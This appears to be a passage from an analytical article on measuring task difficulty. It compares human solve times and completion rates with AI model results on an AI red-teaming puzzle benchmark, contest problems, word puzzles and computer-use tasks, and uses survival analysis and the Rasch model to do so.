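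*Session time* would be closer than elapsed time to the time users spent working. Mulla and colleagues define a session as a run of submissions to one puzzle with no gap longer than five minutes. They found 19,823 sessions, or about three for each user and puzzle, so breaks were common. Adding up the sessions would remove nights and holidays, but it would also remove any pause for thought longer than five minutes, and a session with one submission would count as zero. The total would be a lower bound on effort, while elapsed time is closer to an upper bound. Session time may also include periods when users weren't paying attention. The University of Tübingen's *Perlentaucher 1*, a dataset from an online route-finding game, comes with a warning that it is not known whether players are doing other things while playing.

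METR's time-horizon study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, uses the geometric mean of successful attempts as the human time for a task, which reduces the effect of extreme values. If three people take 10 minutes and one takes 10,000, the ordinary mean is about 2,500 minutes and the geometric mean is about 56.

All of these averages leave out the people who failed, because solve times exist only for solvers. In the April data, users who did not solve a puzzle spent a median of 42 minutes on it, nearly twice as long as those who did. Leaving them out makes the task look quicker than it is for someone who tries it. Breaks cause the opposite error, but there is no reason to expect the two to cancel.

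Survival analysis, a set of methods that medical statisticians developed for patients who leave a study early, can use data from failed attempts. If a person quits after 40 minutes, it treats their solve time as unknown but longer than 40 minutes. Suppose 100 people start a puzzle. Thirty solve it within ten minutes, and at that point another 30 give up. Of the 40 who continue, ten solve it in the next ten minutes. The completion rate is 40%. The survival estimate multiplies the share of people who didn't solve the puzzle in each period, 70% and then 75%, to get 52.5%. This means an estimated 47.5% would have solved it within 20 minutes if nobody had quit.

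That estimate assumes that the people who quit would have done as well as those who stayed. This is doubtful on a puzzle site, where being stuck is a good reason to quit, and if the assumption fails in this way, the 47.5% is too high. The curve is also easy to misread. If the chance of solving falls after the first ten minutes, people may be getting stuck, or the quick solvers may have left the pool. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) raises the same problem for tasks: averaging over easy and hard ones can hide a constant failure rate within each. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a common type of pooled curve cannot distinguish between the two explanations, however much data goes into it, and shows that repeated runs of the same task can help. Researchers can rerun a model with its memory wiped, but a person who tries a puzzle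 again remembers it, so they cannot repeat a human first run.

### Are the models 5,000 times as efficient?

Dawson and colleagues claim "efficiency advantages of over 5,000×" for models on hard challenges. Turtle is the only puzzle with human data that they label "hard". Its human mean of 1,296.5 hours is about 8,700 times the 8.9 minutes that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet took, about 4,200 times Gemini 2.5 Pro's 18.4 minutes, and about 259,000 times Llama 4's 0.3 minutes. "Over 5,000" is therefore reasonable as arithmetic, but the human figure is the mean calendar time of only four people.

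Turtle first appeared at a contest in Singapore in October 2024, where one person solved it. Most of the four solvers probably succeeded later, and anyone who first tried it at the contest and solved it after New Year would have a recorded solve time of over two months. Each of the three models solved turtle in one of ten runs, and the time in the table excludes the nine failures.

The ratio can depend a lot on which human figure is used. On whatistheflag4, a puzzle with more solvers, the fastest model took 1.6 minutes.

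| Human time for whatistheflag4 | Source | Human time divided by the fastest model's |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, 288.3 hours | Mulla and colleagues | 10,800 |
| Mean, 11.5 hours | Dawson and colleagues | 430 |
| Typical manual solve, 3.9 minutes | Mulla and colleagues | 2.4 |

On the last line, five of the eight models that solved the puzzle were slower than the typical person who solved it by hand. The 3.9-minute figure may exclude breaks and certainly excludes people who failed, so the true advantage is probably larger than a factor of 2.4. But these figures don't support the claim that effort differs by a factor in the thousands.

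The ratio can also be calculated only where a model succeeded. No model solved five of the 27 puzzles, so any calculation of speed leaves them out. People solved all 27 at least occasionally, and the five include brig1 and brig2, which had the longest human times.

A narrower version of the claim holds up well. A company that wants to know whether its chatbot leaks secrets cares when the answer arrives, and a model starts immediately and works through the night. For that purpose, calendar time is the right measure for both users and models, and the models' lead is enormous. The models also seem to be faster on easy puzzles when only working time is counted. If a typical solver of bear4 needed 25 minutes, as in the invented example above, o3-mini would be about 60 times as fast. On turtle, the models found in minutes what 65 of 69 users never found, and ten runs of Llama 4, one of them successful,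 cost about 82 cents in total.

The models in AIRTBench date from early 2025 or before. The best of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 43 of the 70 puzzles, and results on other security benchmarks suggest that current models would do much better. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a cybersecurity model, reports that the best systems' solve rate on 33 contest tasks rose from under 20% to above 80% in two years, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solving 27. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) describes a February 2026 evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute in which the most capable models solved nearly all the medium to hard tasks. Running AIRTBench on current models would probably fill in many of the blanks in the model columns. Publishing the median solve time, session time and number of quitters for each puzzle could do more for the speed comparison, and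 Dreadnode can calculate all three from logs it already has.

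## What a completion rate says about difficulty

A completion rate depends on both the task and the people who attempt it. Even if the log is clean, a rate of 38% may come from beginners trying an easy task or from experts trying a hard one. For this reason, Pelánek, Effenberger and Čechák distinguish complexity from difficulty in *Complexity and Difficulty of Items in Learning Systems*. Complexity depends on the task alone, for example on the number of steps in its solution, while difficulty depends on how a particular group of people performs in a particular setting. One of their examples is a programming exercise that asks for all the divisors of a number. Students who have just practised functions and remainders find the same exercise easier than students who get it as their first problem.

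### The Rasch model

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch proposed a simple way to separate the task from the crowd. His model is the most basic member of a family called item response theory, which testing agencies use to compare exam questions. It gives each person one number, their ability, and each task one number, its difficulty parameter:

P(solve) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

P(solve) is the probability that this person solves this task, and e is about 2.718. Ability and difficulty are on the same scale, and the probability depends only on the gap between them. If they are equal, the person has a 50% chance. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by e. A person one unit above the task's difficulty therefore has a 73% chance, and a person one unit below it has a 27% chance.

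Suppose that people of ability −0.5 try one task and people of ability 1.5 try another.

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 0 | 2 |
| Ability of the people who tried it | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Completion rate | 38% | 38% |
| Chance of success for a solver of ability 1 | 73% | 27% |

Each crowd's ability is half a unit below the difficulty of its task, so both completion rates are 38%. But a solver of ability 1 would complete nearly three-quarters of tasks like A and only about a quarter of tasks like B.

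If the people who tried task B had an ability of 2.5, its completion rate would be 62%, and the harder task would even look easier. Cankar's *Allowing Examinee Choice in Educational Testing* describes how this could happen in exams that let students choose their questions. If strong students pick the hard question and solve it, while weak students pick the easy one and struggle, the hard question will have the higher percentage of correct answers.

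Real crowds vary in ability. If half the people who tried task A had an ability of −2.5 and half had 1.5, their average would still be −0.5, but the completion rate would be 45%. So a researcher can't work out a task's difficulty from the crowd's average ability and the completion rate alone. Software for these models uses the full table of which users solved which tasks.

### Separating the task from the crowd

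A single completion rate, such as 38%, reflects only the gap between the crowd's ability and the task's difficulty. Adding ten units to both would leave the rate unchanged. To compare the difficulty of tasks A and B, a researcher needs some people who tried both, or a chain of other tasks that connects A to B, with some people trying each neighboring pair.

The Rasch model lets a researcher compare the two tasks using only the people who solved exactly one of them. The odds that such a person solved A rather than B are e raised to the difference in difficulty. The difference here is two units, so the odds are e², or about 7.4 to 1. Ability cancels out of the calculation, so these odds are the same for beginners and experts. If 88 out of 100 such people solved A, the researcher can conclude that B is about two units harder without knowing how good any of them are.

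Such chains can be long. *Equitable Test Equating* (Wright, 1993) describes 36 mathematics tests of increasing difficulty, each sharing some questions with others in the sequence. The overlap was enough to put 3,000 questions and 12,000 pupils on one scale, although no pupil could have answered more than a fraction of the questions.

The method assumes that doing one task doesn't teach people how to do the next. On a practice site it often does, and most users may attempt the tasks in the same order. *Item Ordering Biases in Educational Data* (2019) uses simulated data to show that the order in which students solve problems can lead to misleading conclusions.

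Random assignment is the other solution. If a site gives each user a random task, the groups attempting each task will have about the same ability, and a researcher can compare the raw completion rates. This works only if users attempt the task they are given, because users who can skip tasks are again choosing which ones to attempt.

Each task needs enough attempts for its difficulty to be estimated precisely. *Difficulty as a Proxy for Measuring Intrinsic Cognitive Load Item* (2025), which fits the Rasch model to logs from a learning platform, keeps each learner's first attempt at a question and drops questions with fewer than 100 responses. This removed 1,425 of the 3,040 questions that had no reading passage. With 100 attempts and a 38% success rate, the standard error of a task's difficulty is at least 0.2 units on the Rasch scale. With ten attempts it is at least 0.65, which is too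 large to distinguish most tasks from their neighbours. However, the cutoff can skew the set of questions that remain, because those that few people try may be unusually hard or dull.

### Skipped tasks

Statisticians call data *missing at random* if the gaps depend only on things the researcher can see. If a site gives harder tasks to people who have done well so far, their earlier results are in the log, and a model that uses those results can allow for the selection. But if someone skips a task because it looks too hard for them, the gap depends on the answer they would have given, which nobody recorded, so the data are not missing at random.

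Suppose 100 people of ability 0 open a task of difficulty 1. If they all tried it, 27 would solve it. But 50 decide it looks too hard and leave, including five who would have solved it. Of the 50 who try, 22 succeed.

| How the researcher treats the 50 who left | Completion rate | Estimated difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 44% | 0.24 |
| Counts them as failures | 22% | 1.27 |
| Knows what they would have done | 27% | 1.00 |

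Leaving out the people who skipped the task makes it look much too easy, and counting them as failures makes it look somewhat too hard. The Rasch model can't correct the first error, because these people all have the same ability on other tasks. Those who stayed and those who left differ in how well they expected to do on this one. Bradlow and Thomas (1998) show in *Item Response Theory Models Applied to Data Allowing Examinee Choice* that, except in extraordinary circumstances, the standard methods are valid only if people's choices give no further information of this kind beyond their recorded answers.

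Lord (1973), in *Estimation of Latent Ability and Item Parameters When There Are Omitted Responses*, concluded that counting skips as failures is not a proper way to estimate either ability or difficulty. *Performance of Missing Data Approaches Under Nonignorable Missing Data Conditions* found in simulations that this method gave unbiased results only in very specific cases. Ignoring the skips was only slightly more biased than using a special model for them, so it is a reasonable default for a school test with a few blanks. A puzzle site like Crucible is a harder case because the median user attempted two puzzles, which leaves nearly the whole table of users and puzzles blank.

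People are also poor judges of what they can do. *On Giving Test Takers a Choice among Constructive Response Items* (Wang, 1999) studied 18,462 students who took the 1989 Advanced Placement chemistry exam, a US high-school exam that let them choose among five essay questions. The more popular an essay was, the lower its average score. A follow-up with 618 students in Hawaii, *Understanding Psychological Processes That Underlie Test Takers' Choices of Constructed Response Items* (Wang, 1999), found that students preferred essays that looked easier, though some of these may not have been, and tended to assume that familiar topics were easy. If people misjudge tasks this often, skipping may distort completion rates less than in the example above, or in the opposite direction.

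The only sure way to find out is to have people try the tasks they would have skipped. *On the Viability of Some Untestable Assumptions in Equating Exams* (Thissen, Wainer and Wang, 1993) reports an experiment in which 213 chemistry students chose the multiple-choice questions they preferred and then had to answer all of them. The paper concludes that an exam with a free choice of questions can be fair only if the choice was unnecessary. To adjust for the difficulty of the chosen questions, an examiner has to know how students would have done on the others, and an examiner who knows that didn't need to offer the choice. A platform can solve this problem more easily than an exam board, by keeping free choice for most visitors and paying a small random sample to attempt tasks it assigns.

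### How Codeforces rates problems

Codeforces rates problems on the same scale as contestants. According to its announcement of the system, a contestant in a typical contest has about a 50% chance of solving a problem whose rating equals their own. The chance is about 75% for a contestant rated 200 points above the problem and 90% for one rated 400 points above it.

These figures fit the standard Elo formula from chess, which is the Rasch model in different units. One Rasch unit is about 174 Codeforces points, so tasks A and B would be about 350 points apart. By this formula, a problem would have a rating of 2000 if five out of ten contestants rated 2000 solve it, and about 1618 if nine do.

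Problem ratings use only solves made during the contest. Contestants all see the problem for the first time, have the same deadline and can't yet read the official solution. Most also want to protect their own rating, so they have a reason to try. This makes a problem's rating much better evidence of difficulty than a count of everyone who has ever solved it.

AI researchers also use these ratings. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) divides the problems in a programming benchmark into easy (up to 2000), medium (up to 3000) and hard (above 3000). An error in a problem's rating can put it in the wrong group.

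One such error arose because strong contestants skipped hard problems. Codeforces runs "Div. 3" rounds for its weaker contestants, and stronger ones can enter unofficially. In 2020 Mike Mirzayanov, who runs the site, explained that many strong entrants had not tried the hard problems in these rounds. The rating formula counted the skipped problems as failures, which raised their ratings. A user's post, *Setting problem difficulties*, cites a Div. 3 problem rated 2600. Unofficial contestants with that rating should have had an even chance of solving it, but some of them had finished the whole round in about an hour.

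Unofficial entrants sometimes provide the best evidence about a hard problem, because few official entrants can solve it. Mirzayanov changed the formula rather than exclude them, and asked users to report ratings that still looked wrong. According to users' comments, one problem's rating went from 2800 to 1600 and then to 2500, although the contest had long been over and only the method had changed. Under the Elo formula, a contestant rated 2200 would have had a 3% chance of solving the problem at the first rating, 97% at the second and 15% at the third.

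Ratings are least reliable at the extremes. Users pointed to a problem rated 3700 that nobody had solved during its contest, although about 130 people had solved it afterward. If nobody solves a problem, the results show only that it was too hard for those contestants in the time they had. Mirzayanov has since limited all ratings to between 800 and 3500.

### Acceptance rates on practice sites

Many practice sites publish an acceptance rate, the share of submissions that pass. Repeated tries can make it much lower than the completion rate, as with the 2% success rate of Crucible submissions. A common mistake can lower the acceptance rate by causing many failed submissions, even if everyone eventually corrects it. A problem so hard that most people submit nothing may have a high acceptance rate.

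Extra tries can only raise a completion rate, so they can make a problem look easier. *Extending Item Response Theory to Online Homework* (Kortemeyer, 2014) examines a physics course in which 256 students had 401 online problems and almost unlimited tries at the numerical ones. The more tries the analysis counted, the easier the problems appeared.

Counting only first attempts didn't help much. Students knew they could try again, and earlier research had found that they guessed on about half of their first attempts. Kortemeyer compared estimates of students' ability from homework with estimates from exams. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the agreement was 0.67 for first attempts and 0.64 for all attempts. For first attempts in the first quarter of the semester, it was 0.72, perhaps because students were still taking them seriously.

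Copying also makes problems look easier. *A New Item Response Theory Model for Open-Ended Online Homework* (Gönülateş and Kortemeyer, 2015) used data from the same course and estimated that students copied about 12% of their first attempts on average, and that a few copied half. When the model allowed for copying, its difficulty estimates went up, because a weak student's correct answer was no longer such strong evidence that the problem was easy. The 12% is inferred from patterns of right answers, not from observed copying.

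A better statistical model can't fully repair such data. Kortemeyer took exam results, which were presumably almost free of copying, and replaced some of the answers with simulated guesses and copies. Once more than a third of the answers had been replaced, the difficulty estimates quickly drifted from the originals. The estimates of students' ability held up until about two-thirds of the answers had been replaced. A log may therefore be too noisy to rank the tasks but still good enough to rank the users.

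Hints have much the same effect as copying if the log records only the final result. On Codeforces, archived problems have tags that name the required technique. Several users asked to see the ratings without the tags, because knowing the technique can give away the main idea. Solving a problem in practice with the tag visible is easier than solving it in a contest without the tag.

Points change what people try and how carefully they try it. *Analytics of Adaptive Online Testing in Practice Over a Decade* (2025) describes a mathematics practice system that shows users' points on a leaderboard only if they answer every question in a sequence correctly, which gives them a good reason to check their work or look up the answer. The system also gives hard questions to users with high estimated ability and easy ones to users with low estimated ability, which pushes the success rates of all the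 questions toward the same middle value. This is good for practice, but it removes most of the information about difficulty from the raw rates.

### Low completion for other reasons

A task can have a low completion rate because it is badly written. If the instructions are unclear, able people fail too. Researchers can look for this by measuring each task's *discrimination*, which is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. Gönülateş and Kortemeyer call a question unusable if its discrimination is negative, meaning that weaker students do better than stronger ones. The cause may be a subtle point that only strong students notice, or a wrong answer key.

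Ambiguous answers are harder to find by reading the task. Toborek, Müller and Bauckhage (2026), in *Four Quadrants of Difficulty*, examined a dataset in which several people judged how the meanings of two sentences were related. Disagreement barely correlated with the sentences' length, grammatical complexity or rare words, and they suggest that most of it came from real ambiguity. If many strong users of a puzzle site give the same wrong answer, that answer may be just as defensible as the official one.

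Whether length counts as difficulty is more debatable. *MOHS hardness*, a difficulty scale for mathematical olympiad problems, has a separate level for problems too tedious for a timed exam, including some too long to work through by hand. On Codeforces, one user complained that a problem called "Monsters and Potions" was rated 2500 only because nobody wanted to read its long statement, and put its true rating at about 1500. Another replied that understanding the statement is arguably part of solving the problem. Reading carefully is a skill, but if most teams never read the statement, the rating measures their patience, and a benchmark that uses it to measure reasoning will be wrong.

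People abandon dull tasks as well as hard ones. *Analysis of Learner Independent Variables for Estimating Assessment Items Difficulty Level* (2022) lists motivation and anxiety among the reasons a student may find a question harder than it inherently is. Boredom and despair can look identical in a log, since either may lead a user to make one or two submissions and then stop, as with the users who left partway through Crucible's puzzle series. A one-question survey when people leave would help to distinguish boredom from despair.

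A task's completion rate also depends on when people start it. If organisers release a task on the last day of a ten-day contest, people have a tenth of the time to solve it, and some have already stopped competing. People can also start a task late because they overlooked it. One Codeforces user described a contest with five very easy problems, of which the top teams happened to solve only four early on. Weaker teams used the scoreboard to decide what to try, so they went on to harder problems that already had solves. By the time someone noticed the fifth easy problem, there was no time left to solve it, and it ended with few solves despite being very easy. Timing each user from the moment they open the task helps with late release, but it doesn't account for people who never opened it.

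### When the raw rate is good enough

When the same people all have to attempt every task, raw completion rates rank the tasks correctly by difficulty, apart from chance variation. This is because, under the Rasch model, every person is more likely to complete an easier task than a harder one. Everyone attempts every task in an ordinary exam, or in a paid panel whose members work through the whole benchmark, so fitting a model would add little to the ranking.

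Raw rates can also be enough to show which task is harder when the gap is very large. In AIRTBench, 148 of 180 users solved bear4 and 4 of 69 solved turtle. For the two puzzles to be equally difficult, turtle's users would have to be about 4.3 Rasch units less able than bear4's, roughly the difference between a 50% and a 1% chance of solving the same task. That is very unlikely for a puzzle that first appeared at a security contest. By contrast, the completion rates for parts 4 and 5 of whatistheflag, 56% and 47%, are only about 0.35 units apart, so a small difference in ability between the two groups of users could explain the whole gap.

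A completion rate is useful when the question is about a site's own visitors. To predict how many of next month's visitors will finish a task, a site should use last month's completion rate, including the people who got bored and quit, as long as it expects similar visitors. Pelánek and colleagues argue that there is no single correct measure of difficulty, only measures that suit particular purposes.

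Even a correct ranking doesn't show how far apart the tasks are. For the same person, a task with a 73% chance of success is about one unit easier on the log-odds scale than a task with a 50% chance. A task with a 95% chance is also about one unit easier than a task with an 88% chance, although the gap is only seven percentage points instead of 23. This matters if a researcher reports that a new set of tasks is "twice as hard" because its completion rate is half as high, but not if they only want to sort tasks into easy, medium and hard.

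## Whether tasks that are hard for people are hard for models

A human completion rate can predict a model's results only if people and models tend to find the same tasks hard. A single task rarely shows whether they do. For example, 6% of Crucible's users solved the turtle puzzle, and a weak model solved it once in ten runs. This could mean that the puzzle was hard for both, or that a weak model can do what most people can't. Studies that give many tasks to both groups usually report a rank correlation, which is 1 if the tasks have the same order of difficulty for both groups, 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

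### A security contest with new tasks

Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) ran a 24-hour contest on a university campus, described in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*. All 17 tasks were new, so models could not have learned the solutions in training. The researchers also gave the tasks to 12 AI agents, made by pairing each of four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and a way to submit answers) with each of three Claude models. Each agent had up to three attempts at each task. The published percentages are consistent with 43 human teams having competed.

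| Task | Human teams that solved it | Agents that solved it |
|---|---|---|
| Forensics 1 | 86% | 100% |
| Cryptography 1 | 63% | 33% |
| Cryptography 2 | 51% | 75% |
| Other 3, a logic task | 44% | 92% |
| Reverse engineering 2 | 35% | 25% |
| Web 2 | 5% | 33% |
| The five hardest tasks | 0% to 2% | 0% |

Tang and colleagues conclude that tasks that are hard for people are not necessarily hard for agents. Two of their examples are Cryptography 2 and Other 3, which agents solved far more often than people did. But about half the human teams solved these tasks too, so they were among the easier ones for people. Over all 17 tasks, the rank correlation between the published human and agent solve rates is about 0.87. It falls to about 0.67 without the five tasks that no agent and at most one human team solved.

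The strongest agent ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 and came from a team that had done well in NeuroGrid. It solved 12 of the 17 tasks, enough for second place among the human teams. The five it failed were the five that people found hardest. Those five had human solve rates of 3% or lower, and every task it solved had a higher rate.

The contest probably overstates how similar people and models are, because some of the human teams used models. Of the 95 contestants, 41 had an AI assistant that offered the same Claude models, and many of them gave it whole tasks. Tasks that Claude could solve were therefore easier for those teams.

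The agents' solve rates also depend on which agents were tested. Only four agents solved Cryptography 1, and those four solved every cryptography task. The four agents that ran Claude Haiku 3.5, the weakest model, solved at most three of the 17 tasks each. A test with fewer weak agents would have made Cryptography 1 look much easier for AI.

The paper's text gives the agents' lead on Other 3 as 51.16 percentage points, but the difference between the scores, 91.67 and 44.19, is 47.48. The gaps for whole categories are sums over tasks, not averages, so the agents' lead of 55.62 points in the "Other" category is the total for five tasks, or about 11 points per task.

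### Word puzzles and exams

Much larger human samples are available for Spelling Bee, a daily *New York Times* puzzle. Players make as many words as they can from seven letters, and every word must include one particular letter. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) compares how often each word was missed by players and by 39 model configurations on 58 puzzles, with results from 10,000 players for each puzzle. The rank correlation was between 0.28 and 0.42, depending on the model, so the human ranking accounts for only about 8% to 18% of the variation in a model's ranking.

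Some exceptions are extreme. Models found "loll" only 1.7% of the time, although 83.4% of players found it, and they found "data" only 6.2% of the time, although 91.1% of players found it. The model averages exaggerate the contrast, because 30 of the 39 configurations were Qwen3 models, and the best-scoring of those found only 23% of the words. Even if all 30 had done that well and the other nine had matched the best model's 68%, models would have found the average word only about a third of the time.

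Still, the better models also missed "loll" almost every time. It appeared in three puzzles, which gave the 39 configurations 117 chances to find it, and the published miss rate means they found it twice. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini had 27 of those chances, so they missed it at least 25 times. Both are small models from 2025, and newer models may do better.

Players had some advantages. The site offers hints, such as a list of the first two letters of the remaining words. All ten words on Tuck and Verma's list of systematic failures also appeared in at least three of the 58 puzzles, so regular players may have learned them.

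Tuck and Verma report that models agreed with each other, with an average correlation of 0.457, more than they agreed with people. But they calculated this figure from scores on whole puzzles, while they compared models with people on single words. Averaging over the 47 words in a typical puzzle removes a lot of noise, so the two figures don't show whether models agree more with each other or with people.

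Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, found a similar pattern with exam questions, this time comparing the same questions throughout. They asked more than 20 models to predict how hard questions from medical licensing, English reading and US college admission tests were for students. Over 300 students had tried each medical question. The models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.28 with the difficulty for students, and were closer to each other than to the student data.

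Li and colleagues also estimated how hard the questions were for the models to answer, rather than how hard the models predicted they would be for students, by fitting the Rasch model to the models' own right and wrong answers. These estimates matched the students' difficulties even less well than the predictions did. Many questions that students found hard were trivial for the models. The poor match is partly a ceiling effect, because if nearly every model gets most questions right, the answers contain little information about which of those questions is harder.

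The Dutch word puzzles in *The Shared Word* (van Noord and Voors, 2026) are better for studying a strong model, because even the best model still makes mistakes on them. Each puzzle gives three clues to different meanings of one word, and the solver must name it. Nine native speakers answered the 200 test puzzles, with three independent answers per puzzle, and 54% of their answers were right.

| Model | Solved by no one (43 puzzles) | Solved by one (47) | Solved by two (53) | Solved by all three (57) |
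|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 21.3% | 33.3% | 41.5% | 55.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.4% | 50.0% | 68.6% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no reasoning | 46.5% | 63.5% | 75.8% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning | 72.5% | 90.4% | 93.4% | 95.3% |

All 27 models and settings did better on the puzzles that all three people solved than on those that none of them solved. But GPT-5.6 Sol with maximum reasoning still solved nearly three-quarters of the second group, well above the average person's accuracy on the whole test.

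Three answers are a small sample for judging how hard a puzzle is. If 30% of Dutch speakers can solve a puzzle, there is a 34% chance that three of them will all fail, so some of the 43 puzzles were probably only moderately hard. People could also give up. Of the two people who attempted all 200 puzzles, the better one had 79 initially marked wrong, and 47 of those had been left blank.

### Computer work, language tasks and trivia

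*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks such as filing an expense claim, measures how hard a task is for people by the time a skilled user would need. Two annotators timed each task to estimate this. A task counted as hard for agents if five models' average score, including partial credit, was below 0.3.

| Estimated human time | Share of tasks that were hard for agents |
|---|---|
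| Over 2 hours | 76.3% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 57.4% |
| Under 30 minutes | 44.4% |

Tasks that take people longer were harder for agents, but 44.4% of the short ones were hard too. The evidence on short tasks is thin. If the comparison covers all 108 tasks, the percentages fit only a split of 38 long, 61 medium and 9 short tasks, so the 44.4% is four tasks out of nine. On the same assumption, knowing that a task takes people over two hours would raise the chance that it is hard for agents only from 63%, the rate for all tasks, to 76%.

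El Assadi, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *HUME*, compared people with nine language models on sorting texts into categories, ranking documents by relevance and judging how similar two sentences are. Across 19 combinations of task and language, the rank correlation between human and model scores was 0.52. With so few data points, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

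The human scores in *HUME* also come from only one or two annotators per task, all of them co-authors, who worked through 20 to 50 examples. A low score didn't always mean the task required more skill. On one task, annotators had to identify the emotion in a short text. They often disagreed, and some texts could reasonably have had several labels.

The third comparison is a trivia tournament that Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI, Take the Wheel*. Its 23 experienced players worked in teams, each with two AI agents from a pool of 16. In one part of the game, the team gave its own answer before seeing the agents'. The human answers were right 42.8% of the time, and a randomly chosen agent was right 59.4%.

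A plot of human against AI accuracy on each question shows that many were easy for people and hard for AI, or the reverse. This is partly because the question writers aimed for questions on which people and AI would have different weaknesses, so the plot can't show how common such mismatches are in ordinary trivia.

Even so, human teams and agents often failed on the same questions. At least one of a team's two agents was right on 77.6% of questions, and either an agent or the human team was right on 81.2%, so the human team alone was right on 3.6%. Human teams were right on about 16% of the questions that both agents got wrong, compared with about 51% of those that at least one agent got right.

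### Difficulty labels and broad averages

Many benchmarks have no human solve rates and rely on labels such as "easy" and "hard", which predict model results poorly. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated the difficulty of questions in six benchmarks from the results of thousands of models. They compared these estimates with school grade, expert ratings, question length and similar measures, and found most correlations close to zero. The highest was 0.56, for answer length in a set of mathematics problems, but in several other datasets easier questions tended to have longer answers.

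In *AraLingBench* (2025), a test of Arabic grammar and vocabulary, median model accuracy was 58% on questions that annotators had labeled easy, 50% on medium questions and 54% on hard ones. In the campus contest, agents solved about the same share of the tasks that organizers had labeled medium and hard, between a fifth and a quarter, even though human solve rates predicted the agents' results well. A poor match between labels and model results may therefore mean only that the labels are poor measures of difficulty.

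How much people disagree on a task is also a doubtful measure of its difficulty. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a review of studies in which models graded short written answers, found no reliable link between how well human graders agreed with each other on a question and how well models agreed with the human grades.

Averaging over many items can make people and models look more alike. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) ranks seven types of confusing sentence by how well people and models understand them. The correlation between the two rankings reached 0.929 for OpenAI's o4-mini, the same value as if they differed only by swapping two separate pairs of neighbors. The main exception was garden-path sentences, whose opening words suggest a wrong reading. These were relatively harder for models. A high correlation between seven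 averages doesn't mean that people and models struggle with the same individual sentences.

### What a human solve rate can predict

There is fairly strong evidence that difficulty is partly shared between people and models. Nearly all the studies that measured human performance directly found a positive correlation, and there is overlap even on trivia questions that were meant to separate people from AI. The pattern also holds for a model that is much better than people. In the Dutch test, the 43 puzzles that no one solved were about a fifth of the total but accounted for just over half of GPT-5.6 Sol's errors.

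But models can solve tasks that few people solve. GPT-5.6 Sol solved most of the 43 puzzles. In the campus contest, only two of the 43 human teams solved Web 2, while four of the 12 agents did. This matters most when someone cites a low human solve rate as evidence that a task is safely beyond AI.

A high human solve rate doesn't guarantee that a model will succeed either, as "loll" and the short computer tasks show. Human data are therefore more useful for predicting which tasks will be harder for a model than for predicting its score. To predict the score, a researcher has to test the model on at least some of the tasks, and may have to test again for a newer model. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol both did worse on the Dutch puzzles that no person solved than on the others, but GPT-4.1 scored 31.4% on those puzzles and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 72.5%.

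### Why the exceptions occur

Perception and timing explain some failures on short computer tasks. The agents in *OSWORLD 2.0* worked from still screenshots. In one task, an agent saw the close button of a moving pop-up, but the pop-up had moved by the time it clicked. The run records show this failure directly, so the cause is well supported for tasks of this kind. However, only six of the 108 tasks had continuously changing screens. The test set-up also added a three-second pause after every action, so a faster set-up might make these tasks easier for the same model.

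*Long interaction* is hard for both people and models, though not always to the same degree. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* predicts a model's success from the time a task takes people:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The formula has the same form as the Rasch model, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. METR describes the fit on software tasks as "fairly good".

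*OSWORLD 2.0* presents its results as evidence that the link between how long a task takes people and how hard it is for models carries over only partly to general computer work, but this depends on the measure. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take people under 45 minutes and none that take over 163 minutes. Longer tasks have more steps where one mistake can prevent completion, so human time predicts completion better than it predicts partial progress.

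The campus contest provides more direct evidence that the harness matters in long tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 12, 11, 7 and 3 tasks in the four harnesses. The two weakest harnesses gave the model a fixed or unfamiliar set of tools. With occasional help from a person, the strongest agent solved two of its five remaining tasks. It had been stuck on one of them because its computer had no display, a problem with the set-up that made the task look hard for the model.

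*Spelling* is a less certain explanation for the Spelling Bee results. None of the models' final answers contained a letter outside the allowed seven, so the models could follow that rule, but they had trouble coming up with the words. Tuck and Verma suggest that models are unlikely to produce words with unusual letter patterns, such as doubled consonants, and that they lose track of the rules in longer words. Players were about 1.3 times as successful with four-letter words as with words of seven or more letters, while for models the ratio ranged from 1.5 to over 71.

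Tuck and Verma present both ideas as hypotheses that they did not test. They did examine how models split text into chunks called tokens, which might have hidden the spelling from the models. Among the Qwen3 models, the number of tokens in a word did not help predict failures once the researchers had accounted for the number of letters.

*Recall* has better support, at least for the Dutch puzzles. Common answers were easier for both groups, with a correlation between word frequency and success of 0.45 for models and 0.34 for people. The clues came from Wikipedia, which most models have probably seen in training. Van Noord and Voors gave a simple search program the Wikipedia descriptions of 2,087 possible answers, and it solved 69% of the puzzles, more than the people did. A model that remembers those descriptions has a large advantage. But none of the open-weight models scored above 40%,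 so exposure to Wikipedia isn't enough to do well.

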